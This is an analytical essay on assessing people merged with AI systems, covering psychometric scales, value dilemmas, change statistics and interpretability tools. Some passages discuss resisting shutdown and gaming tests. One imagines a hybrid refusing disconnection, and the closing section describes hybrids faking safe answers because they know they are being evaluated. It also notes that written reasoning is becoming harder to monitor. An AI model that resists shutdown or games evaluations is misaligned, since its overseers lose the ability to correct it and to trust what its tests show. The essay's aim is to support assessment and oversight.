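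The assessors would also test the machine part on its own. AI companies already test their models before release, but a hybrid's machine part would keep learning from one person, and after a year it might differ a lot from the tested version. Its makers would have to repeat the tests after every update and at regular intervals in between. Some of its behaviour might appear only when it was connected to a brain, so good results would be reassuring but incomplete.

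The next stage would be to connect the person and the machine in small steps that the assessors could undo. Doctors do something similar with brain stimulators, raising the current gradually and lowering it if the patient has side effects. Using this approach for a merger is only a proposal. Each step might open more channels, or let the machine influence perception before it could influence decisions. It isn't clear how long to wait between steps. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes that a person and an AI system need at least six months of adapting to each other before the AI counts as part of the person's cognition. If each step took six months, twenty steps would take ten years. After each step, the assessors would have to compare the results with the original baseline as well as with the previous step, because small changes add up.

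People also change without merging. Someone who merges at 30 and has lost interest in parties by 40 may simply have got older. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) argues that comparing a person before and after is therefore not enough, and that they should be compared with people who had a different history over the same period. Suppose merged people's compassion scores fall 0.5 points from baseline, while the scores of similar people who didn't merge fall 0.3 points. The merger then accounts for about 0.2 points of the drop.

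A good control group for a study of merger would be people on a waiting list, with a lottery to decide who merges first, because people who volunteer to merge probably differ from people who don't. Another group could use the same AI system on an ordinary screen, which would separate the effect of being linked to the AI from the effect of the AI itself.

After some time, the assessors would disconnect the machine and test the person alone. Doctors can do this by switching off a stimulator, and learning researchers do it by taking away an AI tutor. In a classroom experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues examine, AI tutoring greatly improved students' results in practice sessions but made no detectable difference to their results on a later exam taken without it.

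A person who scores lower after disconnection may have lost a skill or may only be missing a useful tool. Suppose a translator scores 60 before merging, her machine part scores 80 alone, and the pair scores 90. After disconnection she scores 50, while colleagues who never merged still average 60. The pair did better than either part alone, but her own score has fallen by 10 points. If a few months of practice bring her back to 60, she was only rusty.

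*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* uses a more lenient test, which counts a skill as redistributed rather than lost if the pair does at least as well as the person originally did alone. The test is too easy to pass with a strong machine. The translator and her machine would pass even if she contributed nothing, since the machine scores 80 by itself.

Disconnection can also show whether a new desire depends on the machine, as Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash depended on his stimulator. A desire that persists may still have come from the machine, because a brain can learn a preference while connected and keep it afterward.

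Before any of this begins, the assessors and the person should agree on and write down which results would make the assessors pause, go back a step or disconnect the machine permanently, because afterwards everyone involved would have some reason to explain a bad result away. Many clinical trials have an independent committee that can stop them early, and some AI companies set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, but rules for a change in values would be new.

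The hardest case would be a hybrid that refused disconnection. It might refuse because its values had changed, or because disconnection would now destroy much of what it was. The person could consent to disconnection in writing before the merger, but patients can normally withdraw consent, and a hybrid would probably claim the same right.

### Abilities on a scale for any kind of mind

An IQ test compares a person with other people, so it would be a poor way to measure a mind that differed from all of theirs. Universal psychometrics is an attempt to measure the mental abilities and traits of any subject, whether human, animal or machine. José Hernández-Orallo, who also co-wrote *AI Extenders*, has worked on it with colleagues since the early 2010s. *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) mentions hybrids among the reasons for developing universal psychometrics.

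The approach tries to measure abilities, which *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines as properties that let an individual do well at a range of information-processing tasks. A chess program can win every game without having an ability that helps it with other tasks. A universal test should also be adaptive, giving harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers, because nobody knows in advance how capable an unfamiliar mind will be. None of the AI benchmarks surveyed in 2014 were adaptive.

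Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for what a question demands of a language model, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people think and want. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and they intended each level to be roughly ten times rarer among people than the level below. They then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

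A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, as long as the questions don't demand a higher level on any other scale. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The scores can explain particular failures. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability is only 2.

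These scores would suit hybrids because they don't depend on who else takes the test, and the first hybrid would have no other hybrids to be compared with. An IQ score changes if the comparison group changes, but a score of 4.3 stays the same however many systems take the test. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that humans, animals and machines may all share a moderate number of basic capabilities, to different degrees.

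The scales also predict success on new questions, but less well when the questions come from an unfamiliar benchmark. Given one question that a model would get right and one it would get wrong, the method identified which was which about 75% of the time on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 84% on familiar ones. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models tested, the figure on unfamiliar benchmarks was 71%. Hybrids could be even harder to predict if stronger minds are generally less predictable.

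Applying the scales to a hybrid would take much extra work. The best models in the study already got many of the hardest questions right, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding levels from 5 to 10. The questions would have to be new every time, since the machine part might have been trained on old ones and might remember every test it took. The scales would also need to cover much more than text. Assessors would need more questions that measure how well a system understands other minds, since only about 300 were suitable for this, and it is the ability a hybrid's friends might care about most.

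The assessors would have to test the pair with the link working as well as each part alone. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) goes further and treats intelligence as a property of a person together with their tools, so that testing someone without those tools is like forbidding a literate person to write. That approach is reasonable for judging what a hybrid can do, but it isn't enough to show how the merger has affected the person.

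To call an ability alien, the assessors would also need to know how far it lies outside the human range. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that "human level" often means the level of whichever people were easy to recruit, such as graduate students. They try to set the scales by the whole world's population. In their version, a question's level is

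L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of all people who could answer it correctly and B is how much rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, one person in 100,000 could answer a level 5 question. If B is 3, one in 243 could, and a mind at that level would be merely impressive. To estimate p for people who never took a test, the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from those who did. They could check its answers for groups whose results they had, but most of humanity has never sat these tests.

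All of this assumes that questions people find harder are also harder for the mind being tested. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that this is broadly true of today's AI systems. A hybrid might instead fail easy questions and answer hard ones on the same scale. Its ability score would then mean very little, but this pattern of answers would be good evidence of an alien mind.

An overall rise in accuracy can mislead too. A trainee doctor who starts calling more patients ill will catch more real cases without getting better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found this ambiguity in a study of people who learned to diagnose with AI support. Counting false alarms as well as correct diagnoses would usually resolve it.

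### Questions, choices and dilemmas

Values are harder to test than abilities because there is no answer key. The easiest method is a questionnaire, such as the one based on Shalom Schwartz's theory that Rahman and colleagues used. Thousands of people have filled in such questionnaires, so the assessors could see whether a hybrid's priorities were unusual. But people and language models don't always act on the values they report.

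*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in AI systems, using a set of 3,000 dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Each of the two possible actions supports certain values, such as truthfulness or care, and a model's choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other. The researchers used thousands of these results to rank 16 values, much as chess players are rated from their games.

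When asked directly which values mattered more, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16, but in the dilemmas both put it first. Across all 16 values, the correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With so few values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the models' stated values were almost useless for predicting their choices.

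The rankings from choices also have weaknesses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values each action supported, although people checked a sample of 150 and mostly agreed. The models also chose only between hypothetical actions, such as exposing a fraud, and didn't carry them out. Still, some of the values predicted risky behaviour in a separate test, so the rankings seem to measure something real.

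The assessors could give the same kind of dilemma to the person before the merger, to the machine part alone, and to the hybrid. If the hybrid's ranking had moved away from the person's and towards the machine's, the change probably came from the machine. If it had moved in some other direction, the cause would more likely be a disturbed balance within the brain or a response to new opportunities. No one has used the method this way, and the dilemmas would need rewriting because they are about what an AI system should do.

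Choices with real stakes are better evidence than hypothetical ones. Economists often give people money and let them keep it or share it with a stranger. This test could be too easy for a hybrid so rich that giving away €50 would be no sacrifice. Assessors would have to scale the stakes to its wealth or ask for something that remained scarce, such as an afternoon of its time. They could also look at whom it visited and whether it kept promises that had become inconvenient. Even then, a change in behaviour may not reflect a change in values, since someone may visit their mother less often because they have moved to another city.

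### Telling a real change from noise

Scores on a questionnaire vary from one day to the next even when nothing important has changed. The reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax (1991) set out in *Clinical Significance*, is a common way to allow for this. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient has really improved. It is

(score after − score before) / (SD × √(2(1 − r))).

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people, and r is the retest reliability, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree when the same people take the test twice. A perfectly reliable test would have an r of 1. The formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error. Chance alone would produce an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

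Suppose a scale for concern for others runs from 1 to 6, with an SD of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.75. The denominator of the index is then about 0.57. If a hybrid's score shifts by 0.9 points, the index is 1.59, which could easily be noise. A shift of 1.2 points gives 2.12 and counts as reliable. The shifts of 0.3 to 0.4 points that Rahman and colleagues found in groups of chatbot users would be far too small to detect in one person this way.

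False alarms become common when there are many scales. With ten independent scales and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

One remedy is to raise the threshold to about 2.81, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. On the scale above, only a shift of 1.6 points or more would then count. Another is to repeat the test and act only if the same scale exceeds 1.96 in the same direction both times, which reduces the chance to about 9%. It would fall further if the two comparisons used separate baseline scores, because a shared baseline may itself have been unusually high or low.

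Both remedies make it easier to miss a real change, and the assessors would miss many even without them. If a hybrid's true score shifted by 1.2 points, noise would keep the index below 1.96 about 44% of the time. Testing more often is a better solution. With four sittings before the merger and four after, the smallest shift that counts as reliable falls from 1.1 points to about 0.55, and the assessors would detect a true shift of 1.2 points about 99% of the time. This assumes that the noise in each sitting is independent, so the sittings must be far enough apart for moods to pass.

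The evidence required should also depend on what the assessors do after an alarm. If they can go back a step without harm, a false alarm causes a delay of a few weeks, so a low threshold for pausing makes sense. Permanently disconnecting the machine should require stronger evidence. The index can't provide all of that evidence, because it only shows that a score has changed by more than noise would explain, and such a change might still be growth.

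### When the words change their meaning

A more serious problem is that the person may come to use the scale differently. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished alpha, beta and gamma change in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976). In alpha change, the thing being measured has changed and the scale has stayed the same. In beta change, the person has stretched or shifted the scale. In gamma change, the person has a different idea of what the question is about.

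Suppose a man rates himself 5 out of 6 as a caring friend before he merges and 3 afterwards. He may care less about his friends, which would be alpha change. In beta change, he would care as much as ever but judge himself by a higher standard, perhaps because he now spends his time with other hybrids who notice each other's troubles within seconds. In gamma change, the meaning of "friend" would have changed, perhaps to someone whose memories he shares, so he would be thinking of different people when he answered. The reliable change index can't distinguish these cases, and it would also miss a real loss of concern if he had lowered his standards enough to keep giving himself a 5.

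Medical researchers call a related problem response shift. *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research* (Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, 1999) uses the term for changes in a patient's standards, values or understanding of what makes a good life. Seriously ill patients sometimes rate their lives about as highly as healthy people do, partly because they have come to care about different things. A change in values complicates the measurement of a patient's quality of life, but it may be the main finding in an assessment of a hybrid.

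One of several partial remedies is a "then-test", in which the man would use his present standards to rate how caring he was before the merger. If he also gave his earlier self a 3, his standards had probably changed while his caring had not. But the test relies on memory, and a hybrid's memories might come partly from the machine.

The assessors could instead ask him to rate the people in the same short descriptions before and after the merger. One might describe Anna, who phones a sick friend every week but forgets birthdays. If he rated Anna 5 before the merger and 3 afterwards, he had probably shifted the scale by two points. If he also ranked several of the people in a different order, his idea of friendship had probably changed too. But he might also rate Anna differently because his values had changed, which is what the assessors were trying to find out.

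Statisticians can check whether answers to related questions still correlate as they did before, but they need hundreds of people, and there would be too few hybrids at first. A hybrid's relatives could rate him by standards the merger hadn't directly affected, although living with him might change those too. The simplest precaution is to ask him at the baseline assessment to explain, with examples, what he means by words such as "friend", "promise" and "harm". Assessors could later show him the same examples and ask him to explain any new answers.

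### Comparing concepts in brains and networks

Another way to detect a change in meaning is to look at how the brain represents the things that words refer to. Researchers can't match the parts of a brain one to one with the parts of an artificial network, but they can compare the two using representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008. They present the same items to both systems and measure how much each system's responses differ for every pair of items. They then check whether the pairs that differ more in one system also differ more in the other.

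The same method could compare one person before and after a merger. Suppose brain scans before the merger give a distance of 0.2 between "promise" and "contract", 0.8 between "promise" and "joke", and 0.9 between "contract" and "joke". After the merger, the distances are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The correlation between the two sets of distances is close to zero, mainly because "promise" has moved away from "contract" and towards "joke". A real study would use many more items, such as a hundred words, which would give 4,950 pairs.

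Scientists already compare brains and networks like this, but tracking one person's concepts through a merger would be new. Brain scans are noisy and average over huge numbers of neurons, so the assessors would need repeated scans before the merger to learn how much the distances vary without it. The result also depends on the items they choose. A list of familiar words might never reveal a wholly new distinction that the hybrid had acquired. A change in distances also wouldn't show what the hybrid would do, since someone could come to think of promises quite differently and still keep them.

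Comparing the machine part with other AI systems might help the assessors decide where to look. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are more likely to match human brain responses than features peculiar to one model. If that is right, the assessors should look most closely at the machine part's most unusual features. But shared features could be dangerous too, since many AI systems may have the same value that people dislike.

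### Looking inside the machine part

Researchers can examine an artificial network far more closely than a brain, and their tools have improved. Pierucci and colleagues describe natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into a written description and then try to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activity is to the original, the more information the description has preserved. Another method, the Jacobian lens, finds internal patterns that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. These patterns make up what its developers call J-space, the part of the model's activity that can influence what it says.

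With these tools, researchers could find out whether the machine part represented something missing from its output, such as a plan or a guess about its owner's mood. Changing an internal pattern to see whether behaviour changes gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which features that matched an understandable property of the input had little effect on the network's output. A feature labelled "kindness" might therefore be active whenever kindness came up without affecting the model's decisions. Researchers also have to compare the effect of changing a pattern with the effect of equally large random changes, in case any large change would disrupt the network in the same way.

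None of these methods can prove that a machine part has no unwanted aims. They mostly search for concepts people already have. An accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a truthful description, since the words could be a code that only the autoencoder can decode. J-space might miss much of what matters in a hybrid, because it is defined by its influence on words and an exocortex would send most of its signals straight to the brain.

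Today's models are easiest to monitor through the reasoning they write out before answering, but that reasoning may be getting less useful. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model became harder to monitor. A tightly coupled machine part might not write out any reasoning, so its makers would have to require a readable record. Even a complete record wouldn't settle what the hybrid valued, since Mr. B.'s stimulator held no trace of his new taste.

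### Forecasting before anyone has merged

People deciding whether to merge, or to allow merging, will want a forecast before there are any hybrids to test. One method is to extrapolate from weaker couplings, but curves that fit the same data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that people's values shift by 0.1 points with a link that carries 10 bits a second, by 0.2 points at 100 bits, and by 0.3 points at 1,000. A curve that adds 0.1 points for each tenfold increase in bandwidth fits perfectly and predicts a shift of 0.9 points at a billion bits a second, which is about the most that the corpus callosum could carry. A curve on which the shift triples with each hundredfold increase misses only the middle figure, by less than 0.03 points, but predicts a shift of 8.1 points, which is impossible on a six-point scale.

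More data at low speeds would help to choose between the curves, unless a tight link changes people by a different process. A person can reject a chatbot's suggestion but might never notice one from an exocortex. Brain stimulators also act directly on the brain, but they don't transmit ideas. Extrapolation is therefore most reliable for the next small step, which is a good reason to proceed gradually.

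Simulation allows researchers to study couplings that nobody has built. In one version of the model in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), the quality of a pair's assisted work is

Q_A + αQ_HQ_A,

where Q_A is the AI's contribution, Q_H is the person's remaining ability, and α is how strongly the two reinforce each other. If Q_A is 0.6 and Q_H is 0.5, the pair scores 0.6 when α is 0 and 0.75 when α is 0.5. In the first case, the person might as well not be there. The paper presents the extra term as a test of how the model behaves and not as a law of human-AI cognition.

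The simulation can show what follows from a given α, but no one has measured α for a merged mind, so someone has to choose it. α can also be negative, since people sometimes make an AI system's answers worse. A simulation of values would need many more such numbers. Researchers might instead ask language models to play hybrids, but the models would draw on what people have written about hybrids, which is mostly fiction or philosophy.

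Experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit a formula. Their judgment is weak here mainly because no one has had a chance to learn from mistakes about merged minds, as weather forecasters do when they find out the next day whether it rained. The people who know most about brain implants also often work for companies that sell them, and experts who have read the same thought experiments may agree without independent evidence.

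Forecasters could practice by predicting the results of nearer experiments, such as how many of the next 20 implant patients will seem less agreeable to their relatives after a year. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Forecasts from people with good records would deserve more weight, although skill at predicting the effects of stimulators might not carry over to an exocortex.

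Each of these methods becomes less reliable if the early hybrids know they are being tested. Pierucci and colleagues list awareness of being evaluated, and deliberately doing badly on tests, among the behaviours that safety researchers already look for in AI systems. Even a hybrid without alien values would have a motive to give safe answers, since it would know from the stopping rules which answers would lead to disconnection. A person who had come to depend on an implant might do the same out of fear, and might half believe the answers.

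Good behaviour would be least informative in the early stages, when the assessors could still undo the coupling and the hybrid had most to gain from their approval. A forecast based on those stages could be far too optimistic. The assessors could keep some of their measures secret and compare the hybrid's behaviour in announced tests with its behaviour at other times. They would ethically need to get the person's permission for unannounced checks before the merger, so the hybrid would know that one could come at any time. It might respond by behaving well all the time, which would benefit the people around it for as long as it thought the checks could still lead to disconnection.
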